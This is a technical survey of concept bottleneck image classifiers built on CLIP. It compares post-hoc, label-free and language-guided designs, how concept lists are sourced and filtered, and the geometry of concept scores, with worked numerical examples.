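# Concept bottleneck models built on CLIP: post-hoc, label-free and language-guided designs

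## What a concept bottleneck built on CLIP is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that predicts a class from a layer of named properties, or concepts. Given a photograph of an animal, the model computes a number for each concept on a fixed list, such as "striped fur" or "hooves", then predicts the species from those numbers alone. An ordinary neural network also turns an image into a list of numbers before it predicts a class, but nobody chose what those numbers stand for, and most of them don't correspond to anything a person could name. In a CBM, a person can read the concept numbers and change any that look wrong.

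Since 2022, several research groups have built concept bottlenecks on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can compare any image with any short phrase. Earlier bottlenecks needed people to label which concepts were present in the training images. CLIP can replace those labels with less human effort, though the quality of its substitutes is uneven. Most of these designs leave the large pretrained network unchanged and train only one or two small layers on top of it.

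### The original model and its two costs

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which rebuilt an older idea with modern networks. Systems that recognised faces and animals from lists of attributes appeared in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon overtook them in accuracy. In the 2020 design, one network maps the image to concept values, and a second, smaller one maps those values to the label. Each training example must include the image, its correct concept values and its correct label.

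"Concept Bottleneck Models" compared three ways of training the concept predictor and the label predictor. Independent training fits the label predictor to the true concept values, while sequential training fits it to the values that the concept predictor outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once, with a setting that controls how much concept errors count relative to label errors, so the predicted concepts can shift slightly towards values that help predict the label. The CLIP-based designs mostly follow the sequential order, fixing the concept scores before fitting the label predictor.

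In one test, the model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bottleneck's purpose is clearest in the x-ray task, where replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with radiologists' readings cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade scale of 0 to 3.

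The first drawback, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge, is the work of annotation. The bird data has 112 attributes for each of 11,788 photographs, or about 1.3 million yes-or-no entries. These were so noisy that the researchers replaced them with a majority vote within each species. Needing less training data can partly offset this work. On the x-rays, a bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. But most image collections have no concept labels.

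The second drawback is lower accuracy, though the original experiments showed a smaller loss than later papers describe. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck did no worse than the standard network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds, the bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of images with joint training and about 24% with the other two schemes, against 17.5% for the standard network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) write in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that CBMs often fail to match an unrestricted network, and Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) write in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* that they often fall well short of one, especially on complex datasets. The accuracy problem is less well established than the annotation problem, because the original design can't be trained on datasets without concept labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give that as their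 reason for comparing against it only on the birds.

### How CLIP scores an image against a phrase

Alec Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two encoders. The image encoder E_I turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder E_T turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training works on batches of images with their captions. The procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption in the batch, then adjusts both encoders so that each image moves closer to its own caption and further from the others. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

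sim(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖)

CLIP can encode short phrases such as "striped fur" as well as full captions. The similarity between the phrase's vector and a photograph's vector can serve as a concept score without any labelled examples. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) defines a concept bottleneck built on CLIP as a model that takes the inner product of the image vector with each concept's text vector, rescales the results, and feeds them to a trainable classifier while both encoders stay frozen.

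*Modest-Align* (2025) measured CLIP's scores for matching image–text pairs in four public datasets and found values bunched around 30, after multiplication by CLIP's temperature factor. That factor is about 100 in the released models, so even a good match has a cosine of only about 0.3. A raw score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores other images get on the same phrase, so several designs rescale each concept's scores over the training set. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Kazmierczak and colleagues map them to the range from 0 to 1.

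CLIP places related ideas close to each other, so a concept's score can reflect the presence of other concepts that usually appear with it. Rescaling the scores does not fix this. On a small dataset of cats, dogs and cars, Kazmierczak and colleagues found that the similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so a cat gets a high "tail" score even in a picture of its face.

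### Notation, and the linear probe as a baseline

Let f(x) be the embedding of image x: the vector of d numbers that the backbone, the frozen pretrained network, produces for it. Suppose there are k concepts and N classes. The concept layer W_c is a k × d matrix with one row per concept, and the final layer W_F is an N × k matrix with one row per class. Then

concept scores: s(x) = W_c f(x)

class scores: W_F s(x) + b

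where b holds one constant per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and the softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities. (In Koh and colleagues' own notation f is the label predictor, a different object.) If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, a row of W_c can simply be the text vector of a phrase. With another backbone the embedding and the text vector lie in unrelated spaces, and W_c has to come from training.

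Without the concepts, the model is a linear probe, a single N × d matrix trained directly on f(x) from labelled images, usually by logistic regression. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) compares the linear probe with zero-shot CLIP and language bottlenecks. Zero-shot CLIP uses a matrix of the same shape but doesn't train it, since each row is the text vector of a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. A language bottleneck scores the image against concept phrases and learns only the weights from those scores to the classes.

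The linear probe is the fair baseline for a frozen backbone because it differs from the bottleneck only in lacking the concept layer. If a network trained end to end on the task beats a CLIP-based bottleneck by ten points, some of that gap may be due to features missing from the frozen embedding, not to the concept layer. A probe on the same embedding has the same features available, so its lead over the bottleneck measures the accuracy lost by predicting through concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) defines the accuracy gap this way. Radford and colleagues had a related reason for evaluating CLIP with linear classifiers: fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

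Papers use different baselines, and the baselines' names can be misleading. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports both a probe on the frozen CLIP encoder and a second baseline that also fine-tunes the encoder. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the LaBo design, compares it with an "end-to-end model" that is actually a linear probe on frozen CLIP features. According to *Concepts from Representations* (2026), this probe uses the image features before CLIP's last projection into the shared image–text space, whereas concept scores require the features after it. The probe may therefore have some information that the bottleneck lacks.

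Methods in different papers also often use different backbones, so their raw accuracies are not comparable. *AnyBottle* (2026) therefore trains a separate black-box reference, a small two-layer network, on each method's frozen features, which makes the gap between a method and its reference meaningful.

### Post-hoc and label-free

The terms "post-hoc" and "label-free" often appear together but describe different things. "Post-hoc" means that the bottleneck is added to a trained backbone whose weights stay fixed. "Label-free" means that no person has labeled images for the concepts. The original CBM is neither post-hoc nor label-free.

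Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer two versions of their post-hoc CBM. The first learns each concept from 50 pairs of human-annotated images, one with the concept and one without. It is post-hoc but not label-free, although the annotated images can come from a different dataset than the task. The second takes its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and is both post-hoc and label-free, but it requires CLIP's image encoder as the backbone. Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, is also post-hoc and label-free, and it accepts any backbone. A network trained from scratch to reproduce CLIP's concept scores would be label-free but not post-hoc.

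Usage in the literature is looser than this. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply "post-hoc CBM" to the whole frozen-backbone family, including Label-free CBM, and reserve the abbreviation PCBM for Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method. Their term for what CLIP provides, "surrogate labels", is useful because a label-free model of this kind still has concept labels, but a machine made them and they contain its systematic mistakes.

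All three designs need class labels. They train the final layer to predict the correct class of each training image, as a linear probe does, and LaBo also uses the class labels to select concepts. Building a label-free bottleneck for 200 bird species, for example, still requires photographs labeled by species.

A post-hoc bottleneck cannot recover a concept that the frozen embedding doesn't encode. Koh and colleagues had already measured this risk by training linear classifiers to predict the 112 attributes from the internal features of a standard network trained only to name bird species. The classifiers got 9% of the attribute values wrong, against 3% for a bottleneck model trained directly on the attributes. CLIP's features may suit the purpose better because CLIP was trained with text.

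### A worked example

Take an embedding with d = 2, the concepts "striped fur" and "mane", and the classes tiger and lion. All the numbers are invented. An image has the embedding f(x) = (0.8, 0.6). The row of W_c for "striped fur" is (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "mane" is (0.8, −0.6). The concept scores are then

striped fur: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

mane: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28

Suppose "striped fur" has mean 0.66 and "mane" has mean 0.48 over the training images, both with standard deviation 0.20. The standardised scores are (0.96 − 0.66) / 0.20 = 1.5 and (0.28 − 0.48) / 0.20 = −1.0. The image is well above average for stripes and below average for a mane.

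The final layer multiplies each standardised concept score by a weight for each class. Oikarinen and colleagues call this product the concept's contribution to the class. The contributions add up to the class score because the bias b is set to zero here.

| Concept | Standardised score | Weight, tiger | Contribution, tiger | Weight, lion | Contribution, lion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
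| Striped fur | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Mane | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Class score | | | 1.9 | | −1.1 |

The model predicts tiger, with a softmax probability of about 95%. The contributions in the table explain the prediction. Stripes add 1.5 to the tiger score, and the missing mane, which Oikarinen and colleagues would display as "NOT mane", adds 0.4. The differences between the two classes explain why the model chose tiger over lion. Tiger scores 3.0 points higher, with 1.8 points coming from the stripes and 1.2 from the missing mane.

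Now suppose a person notices a large mane that the model missed and raises the standardised mane score from −1.0 to 2.5. The tiger score falls to 0.5, the lion score rises to 1.7, and the prediction changes from tiger to lion. Koh and colleagues described this kind of correction in their radiologist example.

A linear probe could have produced the same tiger score. Multiplying the layers out gives 1.4 times the first embedding coordinate plus 5.2 times the second, minus 2.34, which is again 1.9. But the weights 1.4 and 5.2 apply to coordinates without names. The concept bottleneck explains the score only if the rows of W_c represent stripes and manes, which can't be verified from this calculation.

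### The three founding designs

Most later work starts from post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM or LaBo. All three share the two-layer form but differ in how they choose concepts and train the final layer. Post-hoc CBM can take concept names from ConceptNet, an open graph of everyday facts, while the other two prompt GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. LaBo then picks its concepts with a submodular function, which scores a set so that each addition adds less to the score the more the set already contains. Post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM train the final layer with the elastic net, a penalty that drives many weights to exactly zero.

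| Design | Concept source | Scoring | Selection | Weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc CBM | Annotated image sets, or ConceptNet | Projection onto learned or CLIP text vectors | No separate step | Sparse linear layer (elastic net) |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3, prompted with class names | Learned projection that imitates CLIP scores | Filters on length, similarity and fit | Sparse linear layer (elastic net) |
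| LaBo | GPT-3 sentences about each class | Dot product with CLIP text vectors | Submodular, equal number per class | Softmax-normalised weights, started from GPT-3's class–concept links |

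## Where the concepts come from and how the lists are filtered

A bottleneck can only explain a prediction with concepts on its list. If "antlers" isn't there, the model has to recognise a deer by something else. Koh and colleagues used lists that experts had drawn up. The CLIP-based designs take theirs from datasets labelled for other purposes, a knowledge graph, a language model or, more recently, the images themselves.

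### Labelled datasets and ConceptNet

The annotated version of post-hoc CBM takes its concepts from datasets that already have concept labels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from BRODEN, a dataset of images labeled with visual properties, including objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). With this general-purpose list, the bottleneck scored 11 points below a linear probe on CIFAR-10 and 18 points below on CIFAR-100, where the classes are finer. How well the concepts fit the task seems to matter more than how many there are. On photographs of skin lesions, eight concepts from dermatology brought the bottleneck close to the original network, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.947 against 0.963.

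The other version looks up each class name in ConceptNet and collects everything linked to it by one of five relations: HasA, IsA, PartOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. "Cat" leads to "whiskers", "truck" to "bumper", and "dog" to "animal" and "canine". This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100. These gains can't be attributed to the new list alone, because the concept vectors also came from a different source, CLIP's text encoder instead of annotated images.

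### Prompting a language model

ConceptNet works best with common single words, while a language model will respond to any class name, though not always correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three prompts per class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For "scuba diver", the features include "flippers" and "a diving tank". Each prompt uses the same two worked examples for every dataset, so a new dataset needs only its class names. Because GPT-3's output varies from run to run, they ran each prompt twice and merged the results.

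The prompt about surroundings puts "the sea" and "a gas station" on the CIFAR-10 list, and both remain after filtering. A model that recognises ships partly by the sea may well be accurate, and an explanation that mentions the sea would correctly describe how the model works, but the sea is not a feature of a ship. For CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species from the original CBM experiments, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about features.

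LaBo collects far more text, with 500 GPT-3 sentences for each class. Yang and colleagues used five prompt templates, which ask for a description of what the class looks like, its appearance, its colour, its pattern and its shape. Because class names can be ambiguous, they added the general category, such as "flower", after the name for specialised datasets. Without it, GPT-3 described a bishop when asked about the dahlia variety "bishop of llandaff". The sentences are too long to use whole, so a second language model, T5, trained on 500 hand-split examples, splits them into short phrases. For example, it should turn "The hen is brown and has a white chest" into "brown" and "white chest". The prompting costs about $0.20 and takes about five minutes per class.

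Both methods prompt GPT-3 about one class at a time, so it may list features that similar classes share. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) also prompted it with groups of related classes, such as the five aquatic mammals in CIFAR-100, asking which visual features distinguish them in a photograph. For the birds, they built a second list by asking ChatGPT for body parts, colours and shapes and combining the answers into 440 phrases such as "red round wings". With 32 concepts chosen from each pool, accuracy was 47.5% for the combined phrases and 60.3% for GPT-3's free descriptions.

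The prompt's wording affects accuracy less than its meaning does. When Yan and colleagues changed "useful" visual features to "helpful" or "distinctive" ones in the prompt, accuracy on the birds using eight concepts stayed between 30% and 33%. It fell to 19.6% when they asked for "useless" features and to 5.9% when they asked for random features of birds in general.

### Label-free CBM's five filters

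Raw lists contain duplicates, class names and things that never appear in the images. Oikarinen and colleagues remove these with five filters and show the effect on a CIFAR-10 list that starts with 177 concepts.

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
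| Class names | Its similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "animal", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Duplicates | Its similarity to another concept on the list is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean", "a street" | 154 |
| CLIP activation | Its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "a mechanic", "passengers" | 147 |
| Projection | Its learned score matches CLIP's score poorly (below 0.45) | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

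The class-name and duplicate filters compare phrases by combining two cosine similarities, one from CLIP's text encoder and one from a separate sentence encoder. For example, the duplicate filter removes "the ocean" because "the sea" is already in the list. The projection filter runs last because it needs a trained concept layer. It checks on held-out images whether the layer has learned to imitate CLIP on each concept.

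The CLIP activation filter is meant to remove concepts that are missing from the training images, but it only measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase. It removed "legs" from the CIFAR-10 concepts, even though six of the ten classes are animals with legs, because CLIP responds weakly to such small images. This is also why the cutoff varies by dataset. It is 0.25 for the two CIFAR datasets, 0.26 for the bird dataset, and 0.28 for ImageNet (1,000 classes of objects and animals) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene). The other four cutoffs are the same for every dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the values mainly by trial and error, looking for models whose explanations seemed useful.

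LaBo has no comparable length limit. One of its top concepts for "badger" is "short legs and long body make it an excellent digger", which makes at least two claims about appearance and one about behaviour. If that phrase scores high, a reader can't tell which part CLIP responded to. The 30-character rule prevents most such cases, but it also excludes some precise descriptions.

### What the filters change

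Oikarinen and colleagues retrained the model with one filter switched off at a time.

| Filters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| No length filter | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| No class-name filter | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
| No duplicate filter | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
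| No CLIP activation filter | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| No projection filter | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| None | 86.56% | 177 | – | 9,087 |

Removing filters barely changes accuracy, except on ImageNet, where the model without the duplicate filter lost a percentage point. That model was also less sparse, because the researchers couldn't get it down to the usual number of non-zero weights. They suspect that having so many concepts made optimisation harder. With no filters at all, the ImageNet model needed more memory than they had. So removing duplicates is useful on a large dataset even if nobody reads the explanations.

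On CIFAR-10, models with a filter removed all did slightly better than the fully filtered one. This isn't surprising, since the final layer can give useless concepts a weight of zero, and filtering can also remove useful ones. Class names are especially useful to the classifier because CLIP's score for "a car" is already a decent car detector. Removing the filter that excludes them produced the largest gain, about half a point.

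The filters mainly change the explanation a person reads. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" has a small positive weight. In the filtered model, the largest weights belong to four wheels and a steering wheel. The two models are almost equally accurate, but only the filtered model's weights explain its prediction. This example covers only one class, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is overall.

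Accuracy also may not reveal that many concepts in a list of several hundred are irrelevant or wrong. Yan and colleagues used phrases made of one to five randomly chosen English words as concepts. With 512 concepts, the random phrases reached 64.8% accuracy on the birds, against 67.6% for GPT-3's descriptions. With four, the random phrases reached 2.4% and the descriptions 13.0%. Their prompt-wording test used eight concepts, which helps explain why a bad prompt lowered accuracy so much there.

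A model's explanations depend partly on which concept list GPT-3 happened to produce. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list again, accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the new model explained the same photographs with partly different concepts and different weights.

### ConceptNet in place of GPT-3

Oikarinen and colleagues also built their model from ConceptNet lists, with the same filters. They split names with more than one word and looked up each part, so "great white shark" became "great", "white" and "shark".

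| Concept source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 86.40% | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| ConceptNet | 86.30% | 63.62% | 2.19% | 42.49% | 71.52% |

Using ConceptNet lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four of the datasets. The loss on ImageNet is under half a point, although many of the concepts there must come from stray words like "great". Given the random-word result, these small losses are weak evidence that the ConceptNet list is nearly as interpretable.

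On the birds, accuracy drops to 2.19%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to names like "Groove billed Ani", for which ConceptNet supplies no concepts. They don't report how many concepts were left. The most likely cause seems to be a very short list, because hundreds of random phrases gave reasonable accuracy on the same birds in Yan and colleagues' experiments, though those used a different backbone and scoring method. The result is a strong reason to use language models when the classes have specialist names. For everyday classes, the accuracy figures give little reason to prefer either source.

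### When a concept restates the answer

Label-free CBM and LaBo are both designed to keep class names out of the concept list, because using the concept "cat" to explain a prediction of "cat" explains nothing. Phrases that are close to the class name but not identical to it are harder to handle.

Oikarinen and colleagues filter out concepts that are too similar to class names, but the filter seems to remove some harmless concepts and miss some that give away the class. On CIFAR-10, it removed "animal" for being too similar to "dog" and "truck driver" for being too similar to "truck", even though "animal" fits six of the ten classes and a truck driver is not a truck. On ImageNet, it kept "a poodle", which the version of their model with a dense final layer lists among the ten concepts that contribute most in its explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle. These errors are possible because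 the filter compares phrases by similarity, and two phrases can be close in meaning without one implying the other.

Whether "a poodle" restates the answer depends partly on the other classes. ImageNet has separate classes for toy, miniature and standard poodles, so the concept narrows a thousand options to three, and other concepts must distinguish between those. In this example the model wrongly predicted a miniature poodle with 96% confidence. The concept helps diagnose this error because it suggests that the model identified the breed correctly but not the size. If the toy poodle were the only poodle class in the dataset, "a poodle" would effectively restate the answer.

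But counting the classes that a concept fits is not enough to judge whether it is a good one. On CIFAR-10, "antlers" fits only deer, just as "a deer" would, but it is still a good concept because a person can look for antlers without first deciding what the animal is. Nobody can check for "a poodle" that way, so even on ImageNet that concept doesn't explain how the model recognised a poodle. "Long, curly hair", which appears in the same explanation, is more informative. By this standard, "a red head" is a fair concept for the red-headed woodpecker, although it repeats part of the name.

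LaBo removes class names from its concepts by matching words instead of meanings. If a phrase contains a class name, Yang and colleagues replace the name with the general category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". If a phrase contains all the words of a class name in a different order, they delete it, as with "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake. These rules would never remove "animal" for resembling "dog", but they miss synonyms and Latin names. One of LaBo's top three concepts for "water lily" is "member of the nymphaeaceae family", which is the Latin name of the water lily family, so the concept nearly names the class and describes nothing visible in a photograph.

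Removing class names from the concepts lowers accuracy only slightly. When Yang and colleagues left them in and trained on 16 images per class, accuracy rose on all five datasets by between 0.03 and 1.8 points. They also found that human-written text can restate the class name more than GPT-3's does, since concepts from WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences lay closer to the class names in CLIP's embedding space. With all the ImageNet training data, accuracy differed by at most 0.15 points among the three sources, but human raters found the GPT-3 concepts more factual and easier to match to images.

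Some concepts in Yan and colleagues' lists still contain class names. The 32 concepts that their method picked for the bird dataset include one about the green heads of male mallards, and the mallard is one of the 200 species to be classified. Their CIFAR-10 list includes "some birds have crests on their heads", and "bird" is a CIFAR-10 class. CLIP may score such a phrase highly because the image shows a bird, whether or not the bird has a crest.

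### Lists from newer models and from images

In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a newer language model, GPT-4, but keep two of Label-free CBM's three prompts and three of its filters, those for length, class names and CLIP activation. They drop the request for superclasses. Instead, GPT-4 sorts the classes into parent categories where the dataset has none, and the bottleneck model predicts both the parent category and the class, each from its own concept list. For a Tibetan mastiff, one part of the model predicts "dog" from general features, and another predicts the breed from specific ones.

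This neatly addresses one part of the class-name problem. "Dog" is now a prediction with its own explanation, so it no longer has to serve as evidence for a breed. "A poodle" remains awkward, since Xie and colleagues allow only one parent level and leave out intermediate categories such as "canine". They also leave out "animal" because they consider its typical features, such as being alive or breathing, hard to see in an image.

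*Concepts from Representations* describes a larger change, a method named PCBM-ReD that starts from the images. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each CLIP image embedding from a small number of active features. To name each feature, the method finds the training images that activate it most, and Llama-3.2 Vision, a model that can read images, describes what in each picture helps to identify its class. A text model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores each on whether it is visible, helps to tell classes apart, and avoids shortcuts such as the background. The method then removes low-scoring candidates. "The sea" as a concept for ships, which Label-free CBM's second prompt is likely to elicit, should fail the shortcut test.

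The resulting lists gave higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset than LaBo-style lists written by an LLM or a list of core WordNet terms. All three kinds of list went through the same selection procedure. In a study, 39 volunteers also rated the explanations as more visible in the image, more faithful to it and more clearly connected to the prediction than explanations from concepts that a language model wrote without seeing images. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using images from that of using newer language models, so some of the improvement may come from the newer models.

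The published examples still contain mistakes. "An animal with a black-tipped tail" is the top concept for a rooster and the second for a Tibetan terrier, whose top concept mentions black and white stripes. One of the top three concepts for "passion flower" refers to the "Passiflora genus", which is the class name in Latin, so using a language model to score concepts for visibility and usefulness evidently doesn't always remove class names either.

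A list that starts from the images is also harder to reuse. In the PCBM-ReD experiments, accuracy fell when the concepts came from a different image encoder than the classifier's. Lists from a language model transfer better, at least in one test. Yan and colleagues chose 32 concepts for classifying birds from GPT-3's descriptions of the ImageNet classes and reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 60.3% using descriptions of the birds themselves.

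## Post-hoc bottlenecks: scoring a frozen embedding against concept vectors

Scoring an image against a named concept requires representing that concept in the backbone's embedding space. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues represents each concept as a vector whose direction is chosen so that images with the concept should lie further along it than images without it. The method computes one score per concept for every training image, then keeps the concept vectors fixed while training a penalised linear layer to predict classes from the scores.

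### Concept vectors from example images

The first way to get a concept vector uses 50 images that show the concept and 50 that don't. The backbone embeds all 100 images, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The concept vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with the concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced these concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 as a tool for analysing trained networks.

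Koh and colleagues had criticized that kind of analysis because, even if some combination of a network's activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. Post-hoc CBM avoids the problem by replacing the network's last layer with a newly trained one that takes only the concept scores as input, so changing a score changes the prediction by a known amount. As with the bird attributes, though, the scores may be less accurate than a trained bottleneck's. On the x-rays, the average correlation with the true concept values was 0.72 for linear probes on a standard network and 0.84 for bottleneck models.

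### Concept vectors from text

With CLIP as the backbone, the vector for stripes can be the text embedding of "stripes", with no example images and no SVM. An SVM normal describes a contrast between two groups of images, so whatever the groups have in common tends to cancel out. This doesn't happen with a text vector, because it has no negative examples. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate cones. Two captions usually have a clearly positive cosine similarity, as do two images, but the similarity between an image and a caption is typically closer to zero. Text vectors therefore seem to share a large component unrelated to any particular concept. For a given image, this component adds the same amount to every concept's score, provided the vectors have equal length.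 The amount can differ between images, which is another reason to be careful when comparing raw scores.

### The score and its geometry

For an image x and a concept vector c_i, the score is

s_i(x) = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Row i of the concept layer W_c is therefore c_i / ‖c_i‖².

For a single concept, this is an exact projection. The point s_i(x) c_i is the closest point to f(x) on the line through c_i, and the score is its position along that line in units of c_i's length. Doubling c_i therefore halves the score. This can matter for SVM normals, whose length depends on how well the example images separate, because smaller scores need larger weights to have the same effect, and the penalty on the final layer discourages large weights. The formula also omits the SVM's offset, so a score of zero doesn't mark the boundary between images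 with and without the concept. The constants in the final layer can make up for this, so the omission affects how a person should read the scores but not what the model can predict.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the full set of scores as the projection of the embedding onto the subspace spanned by the concept vectors. This is right only when the vectors are at right angles to one another. Let C be the matrix with the concept vectors as its rows, and suppose the vectors are linearly independent. The projection of f(x) onto their subspace is Cᵀa(x), where the coordinates are

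a(x) = (C Cᵀ)⁻¹ C f(x)

while the scores are

s(x) = D⁻¹ C f(x)

with D the diagonal matrix of squared lengths. C Cᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of concept vectors, and D keeps only the diagonal. So the coordinates correct for overlap between concepts, and the scores don't.

For example, in a two-dimensional embedding space, the concept vectors (1, 0) for "feathers" and (0.5, 0.866) for "beak" have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. They span the plane, so projecting any embedding onto their span leaves it unchanged.

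| Embedding | Score, feathers | Score, beak | Coordinate, feathers | Coordinate, beak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.866) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.577) | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

The embedding in the first row is the feathers vector, yet it scores 0.5 for "beak". Multiplying each concept vector by its score and adding the results gives (1.25, 0.433) instead of the original embedding, (1, 0).

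The last row matters for anyone who corrects scores by hand. If a person sees that the bird's beak is hidden and changes the beak score from 0.5 to 0, the final layer receives the scores of an embedding with a negative amount of beak, which may not resemble the embedding of any real photograph.

None of this limits what an unpenalised final layer could predict. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, a linear layer can convert scores into coordinates or the reverse. With more concepts than dimensions, the coordinates are no longer unique, though the scores still are. But the scores are hard to interpret, since a high score for "beak" may only mean that the image shows feathers.

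CLIP's text vectors normally overlap, since captions have positive similarities with each other. This overlap is one plausible reason why a picture of a cat's face gets a high "tail" score. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) repeated the post-hoc CBM experiments and saw something similar. When they mapped which parts of an image a concept responds to, the maps highlighted the entire object instead of the specific part.

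Later theory also uses "projection" in the looser sense. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) treat concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders as two ways of choosing a cone, the set of all non-negative combinations of some concept vectors. This helps compare the directions that two methods find. But they also say that both kinds of model project embeddings onto the cone by summing the concept vectors, weighted by their concept values. This sum is not strictly a projection, because a projection leaves any point already in the cone unchanged, and in the example above the sum moves the feathers vector.

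### Rebuilding the embedding from concepts

Sparse decomposition corrects for overlap. It approximates the embedding as a weighted sum of the concept vectors, with as many coefficients as possible equal to zero. For the first embedding in the table, the coefficients are 1 for "feathers" and 0 for "beak".

Bhalla and colleagues' SpLiCE does this for CLIP with a general vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases, taken from the captions of a large training set. It first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average concept vector from each concept, to bring the two cones together, and rescales everything to length 1. Then it finds the non-negative coefficients w that minimise

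‖Cᵀw − z‖² + 2λ Σ_j w_j

where z is the centred image embedding and a larger λ sets more coefficients to zero. Between 5 and 20 usually remain. ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, for example, come out as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The coefficients can't be negative because a negative concept rarely means anything. "Day" has an opposite but "tiger" doesn't.

This method assumes that concepts add together in CLIP's embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and comparing its embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. On ImageNet pictures, the best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the combined image's embedding. The assumption seems roughly right, but it leaves a good deal of the embedding unexplained.

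The decompositions also keep much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but the embeddings rebuilt from them are often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly noise unrelated to the image's meaning. Some of it must come from gaps in the vocabulary, because adding the class names to the list raised accuracy considerably on ImageNet, where many classes are animals that two words can't describe.

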